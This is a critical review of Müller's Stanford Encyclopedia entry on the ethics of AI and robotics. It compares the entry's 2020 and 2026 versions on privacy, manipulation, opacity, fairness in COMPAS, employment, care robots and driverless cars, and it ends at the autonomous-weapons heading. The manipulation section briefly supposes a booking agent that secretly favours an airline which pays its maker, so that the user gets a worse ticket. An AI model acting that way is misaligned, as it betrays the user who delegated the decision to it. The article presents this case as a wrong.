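# Vincent C. Müller's Stanford Encyclopedia entry "Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics"

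## What the entry is, how it selects its problems, and how it was rewritten

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, by the philosopher Vincent C. Müller, surveys the moral questions that artificial intelligence (AI) and robots raise. The encyclopedia, a free, refereed online reference work, published the entry on 30 April 2020. Müller rewrote most of it for the current version, which dates from March 2026. The two versions share many paragraphs but differ in structure and sometimes in what Müller asserts. Here "the 2020 version" means the original text, and "the 2026 version" means the current one.

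### The encyclopedia and its author

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy began in September 1995 at a Stanford research centre whose director, John Perry, wanted an online dictionary of philosophy. Edward N. Zalta turned the idea into a reference work that authors keep revising. By the summer of 2023 it had nearly 1,800 entries. Under the publishing model the encyclopedia describes, subject editors commission an entry from an expert, who submits a private draft. The editors referee the draft and any later substantive updates, and accept or reject each one. They can view an update beside the old text with the differences highlighted. Every quarter, software stores a fixed copy of the whole encyclopedia so that scholars can cite wording that will not change. The 2020 version of Müller's entry is therefore still readable in the Winter 2025 archive.

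Refereeing of this kind checks one person's survey but does not make it a consensus statement. Müller did, however, seek comments widely for the 2020 version. A near-final public draft, *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* (Müller 2019), is dated 3 October. Müller announced the later drafts on Twitter, emailed them to every cited author he could locate, and presented them in Reykjavik, Leeds, Bucharest and Eindhoven. The acknowledgments of the 2020 version name more than thirty commenters, several of whom hold positions that Müller discusses. For the 2026 version he thanks four people for detailed comments.

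Both drafts list his posts at the time as TU Eindhoven, the University of Leeds and the Alan Turing Institute. By 2026 he had his own Centre for Philosophy and AI Research at Erlangen in Germany. He also takes part in some of the debates he surveys. He ran a poll of AI experts with Nick Bostrom, the philosopher best known for warnings about superintelligence, and later co-wrote a paper attacking the logic of those warnings. His self-citations deserve scrutiny, since the 2026 version gives his own 2020 text as its example of the field's first survey articles.

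Eindhoven's research record for *ethics of artificial intelligence and robotics* (2020) gives the publication date as 30 April 2020, and the encyclopedia's list of changes, *New in this Archive* (2026), shows a revision of the main text and bibliography on 27 March 2026. The changes since then have been small. *What's New in the Fall 2026 PDF Library* (2026) lists the entry under minor corrections, and the encyclopedia's *What's New* (2026) shows no further revision between mid-August and 18 November. *What's New* also lists a new related entry by Claus Beisbart on the epistemology of AI (what people can know about and through such systems), published on 16 October.

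### Some terms

In the 2020 version, Müller defines AI as any artificial computational system that shows intelligent behaviour, meaning "complex behaviour that is conducive to reaching goals". This deliberately broad definition covers both a program that only sorts job applications and a hypothetical machine with every human ability, and it does not require that a machine think or feel. In the 2026 version, he drops the one-line definition and suggests treating AI systems as decision-machines.

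Robots are physical machines with sensors and moving parts, such as grippers or wheels, that exert force on the world, so a self-driving car is a robot but a chatbot is not. Many factory robots use no AI and only repeat a fixed script. Both versions of the entry cover everything that is AI, a robot, or both.

Most current AI uses machine learning, in which engineers give a program many examples and the program adjusts itself to capture patterns in them, without anyone writing out the rules. The usual form is a neural network, made of layers of simple connected units whose connection strengths change during training. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, are neural networks that learn from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, which lets them write text. The entry's technical background is unreliable in places. Müller writes in the 2026 version that models are typically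 20–50% the size of their training data, which is far too high for language models. Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers), on roughly 15 trillion word fragments. If each parameter and each fragment counts as one unit, the model is less than 3% the size of its training data.

In ethics, the main contrast is between judging acts by their consequences and judging them by duties. Suppose a company prevents a few crimes by secretly reading its customers' messages. A consequentialist adds up the benefits and harms to everyone affected. Someone who judges by duties may hold that the company wronged its customers even if the benefits outweigh the harms. A third tradition, virtue ethics, starts from character, so a virtue ethicist would consider what an honest or just person would do. Müller says in the 2020 version that he does not choose among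 these traditions.

### How Müller selects the problems

Both versions open with the observation that new technologies attract "concerns", which Müller sorts into four kinds. Some look quaint afterwards, such as the fear that trains travel too fast for the soul. Others were predictably wrong because they assumed that a technology would change human nature, such as the fears that telephones would destroy personal communication and that writing would destroy memory. Some were right but not very important, such as the fear that digital technology would ruin the makers of photographic film. Others were both right and very important. The 2020 version's examples of these are cars killing children and changing the landscape, while the 2026 version's are cars changing towns and smartphones creating dependence.

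This is fine as a warning against panic. But we already know how most of these examples turned out, and Müller gives no rule for telling in advance which category a new worry belongs in, so a reader in 1900 could have classed worries about the car as "quaint".

Müller's second and more important filter is that a problem belongs to ethics only if the right answer is unclear. In the 2020 version, he uses it to criticize press coverage that treats the moral question as settled and only the prediction as uncertain, leaving only technical work. In the 2019 draft, he also gave two reasons why an answer might be unclear, which he unfortunately later cut: people may not know which factors matter, or values and consequences may conflict.

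If a man programs a drone to find and kill his business rival, the case fails the test because the killing is obviously wrong, and the new weapon doesn't change that. A harder case is an army that wants to let a drone select and attack enemy soldiers without a person confirming each strike, when there is decent evidence that the drone would hit fewer civilians than human soldiers do. Fewer deaths count in favour of allowing it. But it may be impossible to hold anyone to account for a mistake, and some people think a machine should never make that decision, however well it performs. This case passes the test because whether such killing is ever permissible is an open question.

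Müller had trouble finding good examples of what the test excludes. In 2019 he named deception, theft and killing. The final draft of *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* (Müller 2020), dated 31 March 2020, listed job loss, theft or killing, and the published text kept that list. Job loss does not fit, because losing work to a machine is not a wrong in the way that theft is. The 2026 version uses fraud and murder, which are much better examples because both words already imply wrongdoing, whereas "killing" also covers self-defence.

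Applied strictly, the test would exclude the plain wrongs that matter most, but Müller does not apply it strictly. A government that uses face recognition to hunt down dissidents, for example, presents no moral puzzle, yet it may do more harm than all the puzzles put together. In the 2020 version, Müller calls the scale of commercial data collection "arguably a scandal", which is a verdict rather than an open question. He also reports that a recruitment system at Amazon discriminated against women, which everyone already knew was unacceptable.

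There are two decent replies on Müller's behalf. First, the remedy for a plain wrong is often unclear. Everyone may agree that a hiring program should not discriminate and still disagree about what fair treatment would be, or who should pay when the program fails. Second, Müller himself adds in the 2026 version that technical systems make some human choices more likely than others. A language model might help somebody build a virus or commit fraud, and his scope now includes cases where AI enables such acts. That lets most of the plain wrongs back in. The resulting criterion is a sensible guide to where philosophers have something to add, but a poor guide to what is important. Müller seems to partly recognise this, because in 2026 he also lists "societal relevance" beside theoretical interest as a ground for inclusion, and the two can easily conflict.

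### Ordering by problem, and the new table of contents

Müller organizes the problems by moral issue rather than by technology. In the 2026 version he describes the field as a grid, with issues along one side and technologies along the other. He discusses privacy, for example, in one section and brings in technologies as they become relevant, rather than covering it separately under face recognition and chatbots. Four technologies still get subsections as worked examples: care robots, sex robots, autonomous vehicles and autonomous weapons.

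The 2020 version groups the issues under three themes. In the first, AI is an object, a tool that people make and use, and the moral questions concern those people. In the second, AI is a subject, and the questions are whether a machine could itself have duties or rights and what ethics would apply to it. The third theme is the "singularity", a supposed point after which AI development escapes human control. Müller explains in the 2019 draft that this theme is separate because it concerns both the use of machines and the ethics for machines. The same system can appear under more than one theme. An autonomous weapon, for example, raises questions about the commander who deploys it and about whether the weapon itself could bear any blame. Both drafts gave each theme its own chapter. The published text puts them all under "Main Debates", in ten sections, and only the abstract still states the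 division.

In 2020 Müller wrote that he had to propose an order "where little order exists". In 2026 he judges that this order has "held up reasonably well", and the two lists mostly support that judgment.

| 2020 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|
| Privacy & Surveillance (2.1) | Privacy & Data Protection (2.1) |
| Manipulation of Behaviour (2.2) | Human Autonomy & Manipulation (2.2) |
| Opacity of AI Systems (2.3) | Epistemic Issues: Opacity & Explainability (2.3) |
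| Bias in Decision Systems (2.4) | Good Decisions: Fairness & Bias (2.4) |
| Human-Robot Interaction (2.5) | Human-Robot Interaction (2.5) |
| Automation and Employment (2.6) | Part of Society, Politics, Economics (2.9) |
| Autonomous Systems (2.7) | Autonomous AI Systems (2.6) |
| Machine Ethics (2.8) and Artificial Moral Agents (2.9) | Moral Status, Machine Ethics, Responsibility (2.7) |
| Singularity (2.10) | Superintelligence & Existential Risk (2.8) |
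| A Note on Policy (1.3), plus policy within the topics | AI Policy (2.10) |

The first five rows barely change. Below them, employment becomes part of a wider treatment of economic justice, and the two sections on machines as moral beings merge. The abstract no longer uses the object and subject scheme, although Müller still describes machine ethics as ethics for "machines as subjects". The largest change is in the final row, and Müller accompanies it with a thesis about what AI ethics is.

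### Ethics, risk and safety

In the 2026 version, Müller sets aside two approaches that are often called ethics. One is policy. The other treats AI ethics as the study of risk, where the task is to identify probable bad outcomes and then find technical and social ways to prevent them. He gives five reasons why this cannot be the whole subject.

1. Some moral considerations do not concern consequences at all, such as a person's right not to be deceived.
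2. Even where consequences are what counts, people disagree about how to value them, and that disagreement is itself ethical.
3. Technical discussion of how to avoid a risk is not part of ethics.
4. Some of the harm is already happening, so "risk" is the wrong word for it.
5. Ethics should also produce a positive picture of a future worth wanting.

These reasons vary in strength. The first is weaker than it looks, because people do speak of the risk that someone's rights will suffer. Müller notes later in the same version that the European Union's AI Act covers "risks to rights" as well as risks in the consequentialist sense. So a risk framework need not be consequentialist, and a defender of one could accept his first reason fairly easily. The second is hard to reject. A hospital may learn from a risk estimate that one diagnostic system misses more cancers and another sends more healthy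 people for biopsies, but not which error is worse. In the third, Müller sets a boundary without arguing for it. The fifth is less about logic than about what he wants from the field, and he repeats it in the abstract and the closing note.

Müller claims only that risk should not be the *entire* frame, which seems right. This also explains how he separates ethics from technical AI safety, sometimes called alignment, which he considers highly important for society and closely related to ethics but not the same thing. Safety engineers work out how to make a system reliably follow some set of instructions or values. Making it reliable doesn't settle which values it should follow or who gets to choose them. In practice the two fields overlap, since an engineer who decides what counts as a harmful answer is taking a moral position.

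### Politics, the environment and policy

The 2026 version makes one sharp criticism of the field, which is that AI ethics traditionally had "an unhealthy obsession with individual choice", at the expense of social and political conditions. Rainer Mühlhoff had made a similar case in 2025 against an ethics of AI centred on the individual, though he was criticising the field and not this entry. For example, a company can use the data of people who agreed to share it to predict the illnesses or debts of people who never agreed, and no single user's choice can prevent that. If privacy is a matter of individual choice, the company has done nothing wrong as long as all its users agreed.

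Müller partly acted on his own criticism. The new section gives separate space to politics, the natural environment and the economy, with references on race, gender, global justice and democracy. But it comes after eight sections that mostly start from a person facing a machine, and its part on politics is thinly argued. Müller writes that AI-generated fake news spreads "farther, faster, deeper, and more broadly than the truth", quoting a 2018 paper by Soroush Vosoughi, Deb Roy and Sinan Aral. They studied true and false stories on Twitter, years before ChatGPT, and attributed the difference more to people than to bots, so their result is not evidence about machine-written news. Müller also sees good reason to think that AI-mediated media directly influenced the 2024 American presidential election, but he cites only one work for this.

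The 2020 version mentioned the environment only briefly, in its section on employment, while the 2026 version gives it a subsection with figures. It reports that AI processors used 0.04% of the world's electricity in 2022, against 0.38% for Bitcoin mining and 1.8–2.6% for all data centres. For 2025, Müller cites an estimate that all AI systems together draw about as much power as the Netherlands. More efficient chips may not help, because cheaper computing can increase use so much that total consumption rises (the Jevons paradox). Müller then wonders what philosophers could contribute. His doubt fits the selection test, since nobody thinks waste is good. But he has just observed that some companies shift their ecological costs onto everyone else, and who ought to bear those costs is a standard question of justice.

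In the 2020 version, Müller expected business and government to resist binding rules on AI and saw a significant risk that regulation would stay "toothless". By 2026 there is plenty of regulation, but he says philosophers have little to do with it. He describes a phase from about 2015 to 2020 when governments and international bodies wrote ethical principles with philosophers' help, followed by one in which lawyers and stakeholders write the actual rules. Philosophers still dispute whether the principles were worth anything; he cites one author who finds them useless and another who calls them work in progress. Gathering the policy material in one place makes the other sections cleaner, but the entry loses the German ethics commission's rules for automated driving, which he quoted in 2020 beside the problem they addressed.

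Two details in the new policy section need correcting. Müller dates the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body that now works with the OECD, to 2022, but its founding members launched it in June 2020. He also lists five levels of risk in the EU's AI Act (unacceptable, high, general, limited and minimal), but the usual count, which the European Commission also gives, is four. "General" presumably refers to general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, which the Act covers in a separate chapter with its own duties.

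## Privacy, manipulation, opacity, bias and jobs

Müller's first four topics build on each other. Companies and governments collect data about people, use it to influence them, and feed it to software that makes decisions about them, often for reasons that nobody can explain and that may be unfair. Employment comes much later in the 2026 version, but the concern is again who gains from these systems and who loses.

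### Privacy

According to control accounts of privacy, people have privacy as long as they decide who gets information about them, while according to access accounts, they lose it only when someone obtains the information. If a woman leaves her diary on a train and the finder returns it unread, she has lost control of it for a while, but nobody has learned anything about her. In the 2026 version, Müller mentions both accounts and the option of combining them, but doesn't choose. The choice matters for AI because a company's software may scan millions of private messages that no employee ever reads. The users have clearly lost control of their messages, but whether anyone has accessed them depends on whether a program counts as "someone", which Müller doesn't address.

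In 2026 he adds the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's idea of contextual integrity, that information should flow only in ways that suit the setting it came from. A patient's doctor may tell a specialist about her depression but not her employer. Müller treats this as a version of the control account, which is questionable, because a doctor may have to report a dangerous infection whatever the patient wants, and that flow can be appropriate. He suggests that the idea applies well to AI-generated images of real people, and here he seems right. Someone who posts a holiday photo has given up secrecy but still has grounds to complain if a stranger turns it into pornography.

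Both versions say that users of search engines and social media pay for "free" services with their data. The companies do not tell users what this data is worth, and manipulate them into providing more. Müller also writes that the data-collecting side of the five largest technology companies appears to rest on deception, addiction and manipulation. This is too sweeping, because Apple mostly sells devices. The 2026 version itself mentions companies that sell protection from surveillance through phone operating systems, and Apple is the obvious example.

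Müller has become less certain about how bad things are. He wrote without qualification that "We have lost control" in a shorter handbook chapter, Müller (2021), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. The 2020 version of the entry adds "arguably" to the same claim, and the 2026 version has it as a heading with a question mark.

Müller's explanation of why the law doesn't help is the same in both versions. A person with a complaint must identify the responsible company, prove what it did and perhaps what it intended, find a court that accepts the case, and get the judgment enforced. Most people will give up along the way, so companies can test products on the public with little fear of liability. This is convincing about individuals but less so about states, which he also includes. In 2023, for example, the Irish regulator had no trouble identifying Meta as the company responsible for sending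 European users' data to the United States, and fined it 1.2 billion euros under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

Technology offers some protection too. Suppose a hospital publishes the number of its patients who have HIV. If the number rises from 42 to 43 on the day a man's neighbour is admitted, he can guess why. Differential privacy prevents this by adding a small random error to each published answer. Formally, let *D* and *D′* be two datasets that differ in one person's record, and let *M* be the procedure that produces the noisy answer. For every set *S* of possible answers, the procedure must satisfy

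Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*].

The number ε sets the strength of the protection. At ε = 0.1, one patient's presence can make any answer at most about 11% more likely, so the neighbour learns almost nothing. Engineers calibrate the noise to the largest difference one person could make to the answer.

Both versions of the entry, and Müller's handbook chapter, wrongly describe this noise as a way to "encrypt" the output. An encrypted message is unreadable without a key that restores it exactly, whereas anyone can read a differentially private answer and no key removes the noise. Someone who can ask the same question many times can still average the noise away, unless the system caps the total number of questions. The method also hides individuals but not general patterns, so a company can still learn that people with certain shopping habits tend to fall into debt. Müller wrote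 in 2020 that such techniques avoid "many of the privacy issues", but in the 2026 version he more sensibly confines them to "some research purposes".

### Manipulation

Companies can use the same data to change what people do. The 2026 version starts from the standard view that a person makes a genuine choice only if she controls what she does and knows enough about it. Manipulation can undermine either condition. A video app can weaken a user's control by starting the next clip automatically at the hour when, according to its data, she has the least willpower. A hotel site that falsely claims only one room is left misinforms her, as do deepfakes, which Müller expected "soon" in 2020 and treats as easy to make in 2026. Manipulation is ancient, but AI makes it possible to find out which trick works on which person, and to do this for millions of people at once.

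The 2020 version defines a nudge as a change to someone's surroundings that predictably leads them to do something good for them, while leaving it easy and cheap to do otherwise. Dark patterns are designs on websites or in games that steer users towards what suits the company. Both can rely on defaults, as when an employer nudges staff into a pension by enrolling them automatically with a simple way to opt out, or an airline uses a pre-ticked box to sell customers travel insurance they don't need. The differences are whose interests the design serves and how hard it is to escape. Müller warns of a slippery slope between the two, which is plausible because the company usually decides what is "good" for the user.

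Both versions contrast heavily regulated gambling with unregulated online manipulation. The contrast was roughly fair in 2020 but is wrong about Europe in 2026. Since February 2024, the EU's Digital Services Act has banned most online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users. Müller cites the same law in his policy section, for disinformation and illegal content.

Müller's most interesting new point, made in a single sentence, is that once people hand their decisions to an AI agent, nobody needs to manipulate them any more. For example, an airline might pay an agent's maker to favour its tickets. A man who asks the agent to book him a flight then gets a worse ticket, though nobody has lied to him or exploited his impulses. Müller calls this the "culmination" of the problem, but delegation is not always a loss of autonomy, as people have long relied on lawyers and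 travel agents. The wrong in the flight example is closer to a broker taking bribes. The remedy would be a duty of loyalty to the user. Better information would not be enough, because he delegates so that he doesn't have to check.

### Opacity

When a bank's software turns down a credit card application, there are three ways in which its reasons may be out of reach:

- The applicant may not know them although the bank does, perhaps because the formula is a trade secret. Disclosure would fix this.
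- The bank's own engineers may not know either. They can inspect every number in a neural network without being able to tell which pattern in the data led to the refusal. The 2026 version calls this "standard opacity", and researchers in explainable AI try to reduce it.
- Perhaps no amount of research could make some systems understandable. Müller calls this "deep" or "essential" opacity, and says only that it "perhaps" exists.

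The third possibility, that some systems are unexplainable in principle, would turn a strict right to an explanation into a ban on using those systems for the decisions it covers. Müller cites his own work among others here but gives no argument. Whether such systems exist depends largely on what counts as an explanation. He notes the usual distinction between the causes of a decision and the reasons a rational agent would give for it. For example, an engineer might trace exactly how an applicant's postcode affected the output, but the applicant could still ask what justifies using postcodes at all.

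The 2020 version reports that the GDPR gives people a "right to explanation", but notes that scholars dispute its scope. Article 22 of the regulation also gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions that software makes alone. The legal scholar Aziz Huq argues against this right in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020). He finds that none of four possible justifications supports a general right: accuracy, the individual's interest in taking part and offering reasons, the lack of individual consideration or reasoned judgment, and harmful effects on society. In Flint, Michigan, for example, a machine-learning tool was very good at finding defective water pipes, but under public pressure the city went back to human judgment in 2018 and found far fewer of them.

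Huq proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision" instead. In the narrow statistical sense, a tool is well calibrated if about 70% of the people it gives a 70% risk go on to do what it predicted. Huq's right also covers due process, privacy and equality, and he would keep machines away from morally charged judgments. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?* gives a practical argument for judging the tool as a whole. If mostly wealthy parents appeal against their children's correctly low grades, and fallible human reviewers give in, the appeals process creates more errors than it removes. Solove and Matsumi (2024) also point out that people often review algorithmic output badly, so adding a person does not reliably help.

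But calibration does little for a person harmed by an error. Huq himself retells the case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. One conscientious official investigated and found the mistake. Even a tool that is accurate overall can do this to someone, and unless she is told the grounds for the decision, she can't show that they are false. But she can't learn from an explanation how the tool treats everyone else. People seem to need both calibration and explanation, at least when the state is deciding about their home or their liberty.

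A more basic objection is that nobody demands this much transparency from humans. Zerilli, Knott, Maclaurin and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that critics hold machines to an unrealistically high standard, perhaps because they overestimate how transparent people are. Some psychological research supports this explanation. Young (2022) describes work by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, who think people wrongly believe they understand how other humans make decisions. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, divides the argument into two premises. The first is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers, and the second is that, if so, the demand for more transparent AI is mistaken.

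The second premise looks weak. If judges and machines are both opaque, one could reasonably ask more of both. There is also reason to ask more of machines in particular, because a single faulty program can repeat the same mistake in thousands of cases, whereas a bad judge affects only the cases in one courtroom. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend a higher standard for machines in two kinds of situation. Müller mentioned the double-standard charge in 2020, and it's a pity that he dropped it, because it is the best challenge to the whole section.

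### Bias

Opacity makes bias hard to detect. Müller distinguishes three kinds. The first is learned prejudice, as when a manager marks down women's applications while sincerely believing in equality. The second is cognitive bias, a general tendency of human thinking, such as noticing evidence that fits what one already believes. In 2026 he stresses that such habits are often a sensible way to cope with limited time and information. The third is systematic error in data. Police records, for instance, partly reflect where officers patrolled, so software that learns from them may send more officers to the same streets, where they will record more crime.

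The 2020 version's best-known case is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts used to estimate whether a defendant would reoffend. Müller reports that its accuracy of 65.2% was no better than that of "a group of random humans", as Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found in 2018. They drew 1,000 defendants at random from 7,214 in Broward County, Florida, and paid 400 people on an online marketplace to judge 50 each. The participants read a short description giving each defendant's age, sex, charge and criminal record, predicted whether the defendant would reoffend within two years, and then learned whether they were right. Twenty people judged each defendant, and their majority vote was the group's prediction.

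The crowd was right in 67% of cases, statistically the same as COMPAS, according to Dartmouth College's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018). COMPAS used 137 pieces of information about each person, but a formula using only age and number of previous convictions did equally well. COMPAS's secret formula therefore gave the courts no more accuracy than the crowd or the simpler formula.

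The comparison overstates human accuracy, though. Bansak (2018), in *Can nonexperts really emulate statistical learning methods?*, notes that single participants averaged only 62%, and the worst scored 38%. He also found that the crowd was overconfident and that simple statistical models gave more trustworthy probabilities, but he tested his own models, so this does not vindicate COMPAS. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the experiment and got nearly the same result, with 64% for people and 65% for COMPAS. But the software was more accurate than people on all three of the other datasets they tried. When the task was to predict violent crime, COMPAS scored 89%. People scored 83% if they received feedback after every answer and 60% if they didn't, and judges rarely get such feedback.

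Even the 89% is unimpressive, because only 11% of those defendants were rearrested for violence, so a program that predicted "no" every time would have done as well. A better test is whether a method ranks people correctly by risk. In one dataset, from a southwestern state, Lin and colleagues gave participants fuller descriptions and no feedback. The half of the defendants whom participants considered riskiest contained 58% of those who later returned to prison, barely better than chance. The half that an existing risk tool rated riskiest contained 74%. The 2020 version's sentence describes the original study accurately but would leave readers with too low an opinion of such tools. The 2026 version drops the case, so its discussion of bias no longer names any specific system.

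The dispute over COMPAS was also about fairness. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk label. The company behind COMPAS replied that the label meant the same for both groups, since about the same share of those labelled high-risk in each group went on to reoffend. Both claims were correct. Müller writes that a mathematical notion of fairness is "hard to come by", but there are several reasonable ones, and the difficulty is that they conflict.

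Suppose a test works equally well on two groups of 200 people, in the sense that in each group it catches 60% of the reoffenders and is correct for 80% of the people it flags.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 100 | 40 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 60 | 24 |
| Non-reoffenders flagged | 15 of 100 | 6 of 160 |
| Share of flags that are right | 80% | 80% |
| Share of non-reoffenders flagged | 15% | 3.75% |

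A harmless person in the first group is four times as likely to get a false alarm as one in the second. This happens because reoffending is more common in the first group. Nobody designed the test to do it, and the test need not use group membership as an input. Flagging 24 harmless people in the second group instead of 6 would equalize the false alarm rates. But then only 24 of the 48 people flagged in that group would reoffend, so a flag would mean a 50% chance of reoffending there and an 80% chance in the first group.

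No cleverer test gets around this. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derives the relation

false positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *c*,

where *p* is the share of the group that reoffends, *v* is the share of flags that are right, and *c* is the share of reoffenders caught. If *v* and *c* are the same for two groups and *p* is not, the false positive rates must differ. In the COMPAS data, *p* was 51% for black defendants and 39% for white ones. Those figures are probably too high, because of an error in ProPublica's dataset that *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) identifies, but the result needs only a difference between the groups.

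Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for risk scores. A score that is calibrated in two groups can have both the same average for reoffenders in each group and the same average for non-reoffenders in each group only if prediction is perfect or the groups reoffend at the same rate. This also applies to human judges, so getting rid of the software would not remove the conflict.

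Müller's account of bias misses this problem because he defines bias as deciding on irrelevant criteria, and the test in the example may use only relevant ones. Calibration doesn't settle the problem either, since COMPAS was roughly calibrated. Which measure should count seems to depend on what happens to the people flagged. If they go to jail, false alarms are very serious, but if they are offered drug treatment, missing someone may be worse. "Reoffending" in such data usually means rearrest, so some of the difference between groups may come from differences in policing.

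### Jobs

Müller describes two ways automation affects work. It directly replaces some skills and makes others more valuable, which changes whom employers want. It also affects jobs indirectly, through the rest of the economy. If software makes translation much cheaper, people may order so much more of it that translators keep their jobs, or they may spend the savings on something else and create jobs there. Workers also retrain and move. Farming employed over 60% of workers in Europe and North America in 1800 and about 5% by 2010, without permanent mass unemployment, although the change was hard on many who lived through it.

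In both versions, Müller says that the current result is job polarisation, in which work grows at the top and bottom of the skill range and shrinks in the middle. His main source for this dates from 2009, well before language models. In the same section of the 2026 version, he argues that AI does well wherever work follows rules and happens on a computer, and his examples are lawyers, investment bankers and engineers, whose jobs are at the top of the skill range. If he is right about them, polarisation may not last, and he should have pointed out the tension.

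Müller writes in 2026 that AI so far "appears" to have increased employment overall, though he sees signs that this will change. His source is a 2025 World Economic Forum publication, presumably the *Future of Jobs Report*, which relies on employers' expectations rather than a count of jobs that AI has created.

It would be hard to count directly the jobs AI eliminates and creates. Companies may blame AI for cuts they wanted to make anyway, and they don't announce when they decide not to hire graduates. Building data centres creates jobs, but these are temporary and of little use to a laid-off graphic designer. Müller's judgment is therefore better read as a report of what employers expect than as a finding about what AI has done to employment.

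Even if total employment holds up, the gains may go to a few people. Müller draws on John Rawls, who held that we should choose the principles of a just society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing whether we will be rich or poor. Rawls thought people would then choose basic liberties for all, and would accept inequalities only if these brought the greatest benefit to the worst off. Müller thinks three features of the AI economy make such justice unlikely if markets are left alone. First, it is largely unregulated, and responsibility in it is hard to assign. Second, its markets tend towards monopoly. Third, its companies own mainly intangible things such as software and need no factory in any particular place, so governments struggle to control them.

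The argument is incomplete. The three features make concentrated wealth likely, but Rawls does not object to concentrated wealth as such. Müller would need to show that the worst off do less well than they would under some other workable arrangement, and he offers little evidence of that. Cheap medical advice from a chatbot might help poor people a great deal while also making its owners billionaires. The three features also fit the industry less well than they did in 2020. Müller repeats them almost word for word from that year's version, but in 2026 he also reports regulation in most countries and AI investment of about half a trillion dollars in 2025. Much of that money pays for enormous data centres, which cannot easily be moved and depend on local electricity and permits. This gives governments that want a share of the gains more leverage than they had in 2020.

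## Robots, autonomous systems and machines as moral agents

Robots replace some workers and also interact directly with people. They lift patients out of bed, drive passengers home and fire at soldiers. When something goes wrong, it is often unclear who is to blame.

### Care and companion robots

Some care robots help staff with tasks such as lifting patients. Others help patients do things themselves, such as eat with a robotic arm, and a few, like the robot seal Paro, give comfort. Müller argues in both versions that these machines perform care tasks without caring about the patient. A nurse who washes a patient may also want him to be well, but a robot has no such wish, so it is deceptive if it acts as if it did. Following the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, Müller allows that a large enough benefit can outweigh the deception.

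The argument works best for patients who can't tell that the robot is a machine. If a woman with dementia believes that Paro is alive, the people who gave it to her are exploiting a false belief. But nobody has deceived a man who knows it is a machine and likes stroking it anyway. The exception for large benefits is also hard to reconcile with Müller's 2026 view that some moral considerations aren't about consequences. If the woman has a right to the truth, the fact that Paro calms her doesn't by itself justify the deception.

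In the 2020 version, Müller wrote that being cared for successfully seems to depend on a carer who really cares. He drops this in the 2026 version and only asks whether feeling cared for by a machine can sometimes be progress. He thinks the real risk is that fewer human carers will remain, which seems right. But he still writes, as he did in 2020, that robots in health care are at the level of "concept studies". That claim was already doubtful in 2020, because the robot seal Paro went on sale in Japan in 2005. Since 2022, New York State has also been giving isolated older people a talking tabletop companion called ElliQ.

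Müller expects that many people will want sex and companion robots, and he reports worries about consent and about users coming to see other people as objects. Philosophers dispute whether friendship with a robot is possible. The 2020 version of the entry cites John Danaher for the view that it is and Sven Nyholm and Lily Frank against it, while the 2026 version cites Danaher and Nyholm together in favour. Müller thinks such a friendship might make people happier even if it lacks depth.

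### Autonomy and driverless cars

Philosophers call a person autonomous if she chooses her own ends and answers for what she does. In robotics, the word describes how far a system works without human control, which is a matter of degree. A robot vacuum cleaner has considerable technical autonomy, but nobody holds it responsible for breaking a vase. Müller concludes that responsibility requires autonomy in the philosophical sense and that technical autonomy is not enough.

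Müller adds in 2026 that higher autonomy "implies higher risk". Driverless cars are a counterexample. The robotaxi company Waymo has repeatedly found that its driverless cars are in far fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. These are the company's own analyses, and they cover only the places where it operates. They are weaker evidence about deaths, because only about 1.2 people die per 100 million miles driven on American roads, and a reliable comparison therefore requires an enormous amount of driving. Still, removing the driver seems to have made these cars safer. A partly autonomous car that relies on a bored human to take over within seconds could well be less safe.

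Müller also mentions a disagreement about whether "level 5" autonomy has arrived. It hasn't, because level 5 means a car can drive anywhere a person could, and Waymo's cars drive only in limited areas.

Much philosophical writing about driverless cars concerns trolley problems. In the simplest one, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. A car whose brakes fail might face a similar choice between a group of pedestrians and its passenger. In the 2020 version, Müller denied that such cases offer anything new to ethical theory or the programming of cars. Philosophers use trolley problems to test theories, for example on whether doing harm is worse than allowing it. They fix the options and assume the agent has perfect knowledge, which no real car has. The common moral problems of driving, such as speeding and risky overtaking,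 set personal interest against the common good, and traffic law already covers most of them. Engineers can therefore program a car to follow the rules, and the main remaining question is when it should break them.

In 2026 Müller still doubts that a real driver or car will ever have to solve a trolley problem. But he no longer says that such cases offer nothing new, only that people debate whether they matter to the ethics of driverless cars. He has also cut the passage on ordinary driving. That is a pity, but it was reasonable to weaken the claim. Suppose a car is passing a cyclist while a lorry approaches. Giving the cyclist more room makes him safer but puts the car's passengers in more danger. The manufacturer has to decide in advance how its cars will handle millions of such encounters, even though they aren't trolley problems, since nobody is certain to die. Traffic law sets at most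 a minimum distance. In 2020 Müller was right about trolley problems but too quick to treat ordinary driving as a matter of following rules.

### Autonomous weapons

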